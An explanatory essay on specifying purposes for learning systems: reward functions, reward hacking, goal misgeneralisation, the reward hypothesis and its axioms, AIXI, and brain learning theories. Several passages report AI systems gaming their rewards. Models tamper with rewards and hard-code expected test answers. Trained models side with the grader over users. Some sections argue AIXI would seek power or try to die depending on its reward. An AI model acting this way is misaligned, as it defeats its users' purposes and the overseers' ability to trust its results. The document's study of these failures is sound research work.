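# Specifying the purpose of systems that learn their own objectives

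## What has to be specified when a system sets some of its own goals

In machine learning, specification means conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. For a program that sorts mail by postcode, designers can write down nearly all of this in advance. Other systems set some of their own goals as they learn, so designers must specify the purpose of such a system without knowing every goal it will adopt.

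Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the classic warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that people who use a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...", since a "colorful imitation" of it could ruin them. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points with a strategy that the country would not survive.

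In those examples, people wrote the purpose badly. But Wiener also described a checkers program that supplied part of its own standard of play. The simplest kind of checkers program scores each possible move with fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom to move. The learning version periodically reviewed the record of past games and chose new weights that fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

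A system that chooses its own goals has to choose them by some criteria. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that these criteria are "meta-objectives" that raise the original problem again, and he rejects the suggestion that such a machine could be left to find the rest of its purpose. The criteria also make Wiener's check harder to carry out. The factory owner can at least read "make as many bottles as possible" before he switches anything on. When a machine arrives at part of its purpose later, he has no complete purpose to read at the start, and whatever the designer did write affects the result only indirectly.

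*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications that can differ. The ideal specification is what the designers want, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The design specification is what they manage to write down, perhaps a formula that penalises slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. A goal that the system sets for itself comes between the formula and the behaviour, and it can be hard to infer from either.

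A purpose is what designers or users want a system to achieve, learn or avoid, whereas an objective is anything the system actually works towards, whoever or whatever set it. A self-generated objective is one the system produced through its own learning or exploration.

### Reinforcement learning in five squares

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the basics with a column of five squares. The agent moves up or down one square at a time, and the game ends when it reaches the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0.

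The squares are the states of this small world and the two moves are the actions. The reward function is the rule that pays 1 for the bottom square and nothing elsewhere. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "always go down". The agent's task is to find a policy that earns a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

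$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. Under the best policy, the values in this little world obey a simple rule:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \right]$$

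In words, a square is worth the reward for the best available move plus the discounted worth of the square $s'$ where that move leads. A computer can find these values by starting with zeros everywhere and applying the rule repeatedly. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the first pass gives the square just above the goal a value of 1, the second gives the middle square 0.9, and the third gives the one above it 0.81. After that the values stop changing, and the best policy is to move down from every square. An agent that does not know the layout has to find the reward by trial and error before any value can spread back from it.

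The discount factor $\gamma$ affects which way the agent moves. At $\gamma = 0$ only the last step before the goal has any value, so the agent has no reason to head towards the goal from further up. At $\gamma = 1$ both moves from the middle square are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still turn round, so the values don't determine which to take. Murphy leaves both $\gamma$ and the reward function to the designer, who has to choose them to reflect the behaviour they want.

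Realistic problems have too many states to list in a table, so a neural network represents the policy and often the value function. Some researchers hold that reward can express everything people mean by goals, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Even if it can, it is still unclear what a network trained on a given reward has learned to pursue.

### Reward and objective

In the five squares, reward and objective are the same, because the calculation covers every square and finds the best possible policy. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people wrongly apply this picture to large neural networks. Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The press triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the act, and those computations were probably about trash. So training produces a system that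 pursues trash. It may later understand what the button does and still have no inclination to press it.

Turner concedes that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but those guarantees assume exploration so thorough that no real-world agent could survive it. The essay mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly in response to reward, and Turner holds the prediction about what such agents will value only weakly. Even if that prediction is wrong, reward is still just the number used to train the system, and somebody has to show that it matches the objective the trained system pursues.

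A system can generate its own objectives in four ways. It may find subgoals on the way to a goal that somebody gave it. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. It may also set itself practice goals out of intrinsic motivation, a built-in signal such as novelty or growing skill that drives learning without an assigned task. Murphy describes a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried, which in the five squares would occasionally send it to the worthless top square.

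A system may also learn its reward function. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these judgements. Learning from human feedback has since become common. "We used to pretend that we'll just write down a reward function", Dragan recalled in a talk on this change, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Value learning takes the idea further by having a system infer what people want. Finally, training can produce an objective that nobody intended, as when an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right.

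The goals a system sets for itself differ considerably in how strongly they are tied to the designer's purpose. A subgoal is justified by the goal it serves, provided the system drops it once it stops helping. A novelty bonus has no connection to anyone's purpose unless the designer builds one in. A learned reward function is as good as the judgements it was learned from and the way the system extends them to new cases. An accidental objective is tied to the designer's purpose only because the two happened to coincide in the training data.

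### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. In Rudner and Toner's example, a boat in a racing video game learned to circle endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Designers sometimes cause this problem by adding small rewards as hints. Murphy notes that a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it and let go over and over.

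For hints of this sort there is a mathematical cure. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any fixed score of how promising a state looks, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The bonuses along any path then cancel in pairs, except for a constant that depends on where the agent started, so the best policy does not change. The footballer loses the bonus it gained for touching the ball when it lets go. Few parts of specification have a proof like this, and the proof assumes that the original reward was right.

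Reward hacking persists as systems become better learners. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to get worse, because a system that is better at finding surprising solutions is also better at finding loopholes. Language models now provide many examples. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games built with deliberate flaws, such as a chance to tamper with the reward, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the same problem outside such games, in current systems that routinely write the expected answers to test cases straight into their code.

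Goal misgeneralisation means learning an objective that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. It can happen even with a flawless reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from reward hacking, where the agent scores high on the reward it was given. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores low once conditions change because it is pursuing a different goal, and it must do so competently, or the failure is only one of skill. The paper's formal definition tests whether the agent's path through the new environment is more probable if the agent pursues some reward function than if it follows a fixed rule with no aim. This test worked in a small grid, but the paper acknowledges that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

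### The CoinRun experiment

Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly for the test, the agent still made its way competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

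The researchers then examined the agent's value function for signs of its objective. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. So the policy and the value function had learned different wrong objectives, even though they belonged to the same agent and were trained on the same reward.

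In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a useful subgoal in training, and the agent had come to pursue it as an objective in its own right.

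The coin problem can be fixed. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent generalised correctly after further learning in the test levels, without any reward information from them. All three remedies use levels in which the coin is away from the right-hand wall, and somebody had to think of making them. Taylor and colleagues wanted learners to detect the ambiguity themselves and ask about it. They retell an old parable about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A better system would have detected that its training photographs included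 no Soviet tanks under cloud.

### Telling one objective from another

Moving a coin is easy, but it is harder to test whether a language model does what its users want or what it expects its grader to reward, because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model further on invented documents to make it believe that its grader prefers one thing and its users or developers another. They then counted how often the model did what each preferred.

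To tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its user, we need a case where the two want different things. Suppose a model learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, and starts to write in it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the model might be pleasing the grader, or might have inferred that the user likes the style too.

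The team applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run without safety training, and the later versions sided more with the grader. This counts somewhat against Turner's prediction but doesn't refute it, because a model can defer to a grader's preferences without preferring reward to a finished task. Turner had also allowed that broad training might favour thoughts about reward, which help in every task, over habits that help in only one. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely.

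A specification for a system that forms its own objectives has to state what the designer fixes, what the system generates, what connects the system's objectives to its purpose, and how to tell whether that connection holds.

For Wiener's checkers program the answers are easy. The programmer fixed the rules, the list of factors to weigh, and winning as the standard. The program generated the weights, its record of won and lost games tied them to winning, and anyone could check the result by playing against it. A war-game machine could be built the same way, with points in place of wins, but nobody could check it by playing. As Wiener observed, humanity would probably be wiped out before anyone had enough experience of real push-button war to program the machine properly.

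## Reward as the one objective behind intelligence

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. As Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made a separate claim in *Reward is enough*, that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities people call intelligence.

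Whether reward can express every goal is a separate question from whether training on reward can produce a very capable system. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why people connect the two. The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and every goal amounts to maximising some reward, then solving reinforcement learning would mean building AI.

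### From a clean kitchen to intelligence

*Reward is enough* argues largely from imagined agents in complicated surroundings. One is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn much reward, the robot would have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where they are, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade small children to make less of it. So one simple reward would require perception, memory, language and social intelligence. The paper extends the argument to learning, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. Speech, for example, is a sequence of actions that influences other agents, so an agent whose reward depends on others has a reason to learn to speak.

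On its weak reading, the hypothesis is that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Scalar reward is not enough*). It's hard to imagine what could refute this, because an observer can find some reward that fits almost any behaviour. The strong reading is that maximising reward is enough to *drive* intelligent behaviour, which is a prediction about what training would produce.

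The evidence for that prediction is thin. Nobody built the kitchen robot. The paper cites DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play Go from only wins and losses, but Go has one clear objective and a program can play it millions of times. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complained that the paper keeps repeating its thesis without offering specific evidence. Roitblat also called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", which is a fair criticism of the weak reading.

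Even opponents of the strong reading give it some support. Vamplew and colleagues grant that reward is enough for learning and imitation, and they cite earlier work in which reward-maximising agents developed languages with a compositional structure. They doubt that the same process would produce subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. However, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that frontier AI systems now get their basic training mainly by predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important role. So the systems that use language best did not learn it mainly by pursuing reward, though perhaps they could have.

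In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) points out that the kitchen robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Designers can forbid this in the reward function, but then a person has to think of the prohibition and reconsider it when the family buys a parakeet or has a baby. The robot can hardly learn by trial and error that it must not kill. This doesn't strictly refute the hypothesis, because a robot that killed people would still need to see, remember and plan. Its reward would have produced those abilities, but not the behaviour its designers wanted.

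Glukhov also argues from economics that neither innovators nor criminals seem to maximise reward. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. A defender could answer that the reward includes a sense of calling as well as money. Glukhov replies that nobody could then identify what an entrepreneur is maximising. The defender has saved the hypothesis by returning to the weak reading, which predicts nothing.

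### A task that no reward expresses

The reward hypothesis is precise enough to check mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. Alice might describe her task by listing the policies she would accept. She then needs a reward function that gives those policies a higher value than all others. The function must be Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the current step.

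Suppose Bob's world has two states, $A$ and $B$, and two actions, 1 and 2. His actions have no effect on where he goes next. Alice accepts exactly those policies that act differently in the two states. Let $V_{12}$ be the value of taking action 1 in $A$ and action 2 in $B$, and so on for the other three policies. Because Bob's actions don't affect his movements, every policy visits the states equally often. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the discounted numbers of visits, then

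$$V_{12} = d_A R(A,1) + d_B R(B,2) \qquad V_{21} = d_A R(A,2) + d_B R(B,1)$$

$$V_{11} = d_A R(A,1) + d_B R(B,1) \qquad V_{22} = d_A R(A,2) + d_B R(B,2)$$

Each line contains the same four terms, so

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward expresses Alice's task. For example, suppose Bob starts in $A$ and alternates between the states, with a discount factor of 0.9, and Alice gives him a reward of 1 for action 1 in $A$ and 1 for action 2 in $B$. Then $V_{12}$ is 10, but $V_{21}$, which she likes just as much, is 0. The two policies she wanted to exclude have values in between, about 5.3 and 4.7.

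A Markov reward can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason. Skalse and Abate give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). A Markov reward makes certain actions optimal in each state, and any policy that chooses only among those actions is optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is switching between them. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

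Alice can solve her problem by including Bob's previous action in the state and giving him a reward of 1 whenever his new action differs from it. In the alternating world, the two acceptable policies are now worth 9 each, the two unacceptable ones are worth zero, and no other behaviour earns the full 9. For the grid, Alice would reward Bob for repeating his last direction. But some tasks depend on much more than the last step, and the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a reward based on the full history may be impractical to learn from.

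Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all these worlds, no reward function could express some of the sets, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, they wanted a policy that was extremely cautious near the fire. An agent learned exactly that policy from the algorithm's reward function, but behaved slightly differently with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

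However, their algorithm needs a description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. So Alice may have to know exactly where Bob will be, which is difficult if he will keep learning in places she hasn't foreseen.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues set out to describe every goal that reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. Two policies that produce the same histories therefore rank equally, even if they would act differently in a state the agent never reaches. That's reasonable if the state is unreachable, but a designer who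 was unsure of this would care how each policy acts there.

They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty.

*Completeness* means that, for any two options, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that this assumption is always appropriate in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values with no common measure, which perhaps include happiness and justice, or even a walk on the beach and breakfast. Having no view on how two things compare is different from finding them equally good, and a reward function cannot represent the difference.

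*Transitivity* rules out preferences that run in a circle. A group's pooled preferences can do so even when each person's do not. Suppose three equal groups of users rank a chatbot's three answers as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Then two-thirds of users prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses pooled preferences like these to show a limit on reward functions learned from human judgements. The differences in reward around any loop must add up to zero, but matching these preferences would require all three differences to be positive.

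*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. A budget can break this axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the limit, plan B earns 10 but goes 1 over, and plan C earns nothing but stays 2 under. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it tosses a coin each day between B and C, it earns 5 on average and stays within the limit, whereas tossing between A and C would earn only 0.5, so it prefers the mix with B. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a small world with two actions.

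*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities violate continuity. For example, if saving time can never justify any risk of killing a pedestrian, then arriving on time is better than every gamble between arriving early and killing one.

Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. When the same step $t$ comes before two possible futures, the designer may care less about which future follows, by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures, and the preference can't reverse. Alice's task breaks this axiom because she wants Bob to take action 2 in $B$ if he takes action 1 in $A$, and action 1 in $B$ if he takes action 2 in $A$.

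A dislike of risk can also break it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. If it always takes 1, it earns 1.5 on average, with a variance of 0.25. If it takes 1 after receiving 0, and 0 after receiving 1, it always earns exactly 1. An agent that subtracts more than 2 from its average reward for each unit of variance should therefore choose the second strategy, but it has to remember the first reward to do so. Here too, including the memory in the state solves the problem.

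When all five axioms hold, there is a utility function $u$ that scores whole histories and satisfies

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with step $t$ and continues as $h$, and $r(t)$ is the reward for that step. The designer always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The formula is much like the rule for the five squares, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

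If a goal satisfies only the first four axioms, a reward still exists in a looser sense. The designer can set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the agent's history. But calculating this reward may require a perfect memory of that history.

The theorem settles the reward hypothesis by listing the assumptions behind the hypothesis. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preference. For example, adding shaping bonuses that cancel along a path leaves the best policy unchanged. The paper also lists languages that can express more than Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic. Markov reward has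 remained the standard partly because it is easy to compute with.

### Several aims and one number

Vamplew and colleagues object to representing an agent's aims as a single number. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and find company, and it can put off eating far longer than it can ignore an injury. *Reward is enough* had anticipated this objection, noting that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. However, a weighted combination can miss good compromises. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for care, 0 for speed and 10 for care, or 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 5, so no choice of weights would make the robot choose the compromise.

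This is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out other ways of combining the two scores into one number. The designer could reward the lower score, and the compromise would win, although the agent would have to track both scores in its state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also denies that having many drives is enough to refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and the state can absorb changes in their importance. The difficulty comes from the form of a drive, for example when it sets a minimum to meet instead of an amount to maximise. Vamplew and colleagues point out that strict priorities, which violate continuity, are also a difficulty.

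Minimums can solve Alice's problem without any memory. She could give Bob two separate kinds of reward, one for action 1 and one for action 2, and accept only policies that earn at least 4.7 of each. In the alternating world, every acceptable policy meets this requirement, while every unacceptable policy earns 10 of one kind and none of the other. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

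Separate rewards also help if people change their minds. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent which receives a separate reward for each aim can learn about all of them, including those that matter little at the moment, so it can adapt almost at once if priorities shift. An agent that has only ever received the total reward has to learn again from a new total.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis a dogma but don't want to abandon it. They ask researchers to recognise that writing a Markov reward function forces the purpose to satisfy the five axioms, and to stay open to other ways of stating goals. This seems right, but a designer still has to decide what to do when a purpose doesn't fit the axioms. If it breaks the fifth, the system may only need a better memory. If it includes absolute priorities, the designer must either use something other than a single reward or put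 a finite value on a life.

### One formula for intelligence

Reward is also central to a well-known mathematical definition of intelligence. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007) concluded in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then had to decide how the agent would learn its goal. A built-in goal would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which is too much to assume. So they used reward, much as an animal trainer uses treats. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

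Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

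In 2000 Hutter had already described the agent that scores highest on this measure, AIXI. Slightly abbreviated from *Quantum AIXI* (2025), its rule for choosing an action at step $t$ is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} G_t \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_t \ldots e_m \mid h,\, a_t \ldots a_m)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. Each hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment assigns a probability to the agent's coming percepts $e_t \ldots e_m$, which include the rewards, given the history $h$ so far and the actions $a_t \ldots a_m$. The hypothesis's weight $w_\nu$ starts proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and rises if the hypothesis predicts well. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to the end of its life at step $m$, and weights the reward in each sequence by that sequence's probability. It then takes the action with the highest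 expected return, assuming it will also choose the best actions later.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that neither AIXI nor the universal intelligence measure is computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. AIXI also depends on its starting assumptions. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), badly chosen initial weights can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally, though extra exploration can help.

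As a theory of intelligence, AIXI leaves a designer almost nothing to set. Its reward comes from outside, which Wyeth and Hutter see as a danger. AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, because power helps to secure reward of any kind. Wyeth and Hutter therefore generalise AIXI so that it can maximise other utility functions over its history, ideally ones that a user could specify.

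Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a certain point, which can be interpreted as a chance that the agent dies there. The usual formula counts everything after that point as zero, and this generalisation makes that choice explicit. At every step in Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can collect 1 safely or collect 2 with a one-in-two risk that everything ends. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe option is worth 1 and always gambling is worth only two-thirds. But if every possible reward were negative, zero would be the best result available and the agent would try to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore determine whether the agent tries to survive, whereas it wouldn't affect the agent's choices if the world could never end.

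Neither the reward hypothesis nor *Reward is enough* helps a designer choose a reward. Bowling and colleagues can construct a reward function from a designer's preferences if the designer already has coherent preferences over every gamble between histories. *Reward is enough* suggests that a kitchen robot might maximise its user's healthy eating, positive feedback or endorphin levels. By the paper's argument, any of these rewards could produce a robot that sees, remembers and talks, but the three robots would serve different meals. Silver and Sutton have since proposed letting the user's feedback adjust the reward function while the system runs.

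## The brain as a general learner with inborn drives

*Reward is enough* argued from imagined robots, but the brain is a real system that learns to see, remember and talk, and rewards such as food and warmth help to train it. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles sight, hearing, movement, planning and language. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere. If so, all its regions may run the same learning procedure and differ in what they can do mainly because they receive different inputs, an idea called the single-learning-algorithm hypothesis.

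The cortex isn't perfectly uniform. Some regions have three layers of cells and others six or more, and the wiring between regions follows regular patterns. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, compares such differences to different settings of one algorithm. Three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, whereas a program for sorting lists couldn't change gradually into one for solving logic puzzles, because the programs in between would do nothing useful. Some neuroscientists still support the hypothesis. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, holds that any adequate theory must show how the cortex approximates a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm.

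### The rewired ferrets

In the best-known test of the hypothesis, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets, removing the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the retina grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it passed their signals to the auditory cortex through its usual connections.

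Normal auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequencies. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that the rewired cortex contained a two-dimensional map of visual space instead. In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. In places the patches meet like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found patches and pinwheels in the rewired auditory cortex too, and its cells were as selective as those in normal visual cortex. But the patches were larger and less regular, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

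To find out what the animals perceived, Sur's group rewired only one side of the brain. They taught the ferrets to go left when the intact side received a light, and right when they heard a sound. Then they presented a light to the rewired side. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, a ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with the normal visual pathway.

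The group then made lesions to check which part of the brain was responsible. Destroying the remaining visual relay on the rewired side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left a ferret able to detect sounds but largely unable to detect lights.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but doubt the usual interpretation. A ferret doesn't need cells that respond best to certain angles to notice a light, so the lesions don't show that the auditory cortex was doing anything new. It may have performed its usual operation on an unusual input. Sur's group had also suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations, whatever input they receive. This interpretation counts against the idea that a region can take on any function, but it fits well with Mountcastle's idea of a uniform cortex. It doesn't settle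 how much of the shared operation is inborn.

### Inborn structure and many cost functions

Jacob Cannell, founder of the company Vast, made a much bolder claim in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), that people learn all their significant mental abilities. In this account, the genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell was arguing against the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a collection of inborn programs for problems such as recognising faces and choosing mates. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, and Cannell thinks the genome can only describe so large a structure as a repeating pattern. Cannell also cites blind people who use their visual cortex to find their way by echoes.

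One reader objected that specialised brain regions are in the same places in nearly everyone, that damage to one can cause a disability as specific as face blindness, and that many newborn mammals already behave in complex ways. Cannell gave a good answer to the point about damage, which was that breaking a computer also destroys the software stored on it. Cannell attributed the newborns' behaviour to older parts of the brain, such as the brainstem.

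The cortex itself also shows evidence of inborn structure. Gradients of signalling molecules and gene-regulating proteins mark out its regions early in development, and neural activity only partly directs the finer structure, according to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on small patches of mouse cortex that each respond mainly to one whisker. After a stroke destroyed one patch, cells in neighbouring patches that already responded to its whisker began to respond more strongly, but only if the researchers plucked all the other whiskers. No new cells began responding to that whisker. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex strengthens abilities it already has, and that even in infancy an inborn blueprint limits what each region can do. No measurement supports Cannell's estimate that culture makes up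 99.999 per cent of the adult mind, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

A general learner also needs something that determines what it learns. Machine-learning systems typically improve by reducing a cost function, which measures how badly they are doing. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, proposed that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between regions and change as an animal grows up. One region might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. They argue that nothing would lead a generic learner, however powerful, to discover the particular things an animal needs in the order it needs them.

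Simple inborn signals could get such learning started. An infant's brain might first pick out faces by detecting two dots above a line, and later use signals about social reward to learn which expressions matter. A duckling memorises what its parent looks like, then uses that memory to set targets that help it learn other skills, such as foraging. So the cortex could be a general learner even if evolution determined much of what it learns.

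### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum (which lies beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum. It "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless at first and improves only through experience, like that of a neural network that starts with random weights. The genome still supplies its learning rules, architecture and settings, so it isn't a blank slate. The theory doesn't depend on a uniform cortex either, because Byrnes would still say that the learning part learns from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places.

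The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), from the same series by Byrnes, compares it to the lines of tax software that attach a certain form for certain states. It contains specific rules for vomiting, getting goosebumps when cold and so on, and it also sends the reward signals that train the learning part. Squirrels and people may have similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem gives a reward for burying nuts and a person's gives one for social status. (Byrnes admits that this is an oversimplification.)

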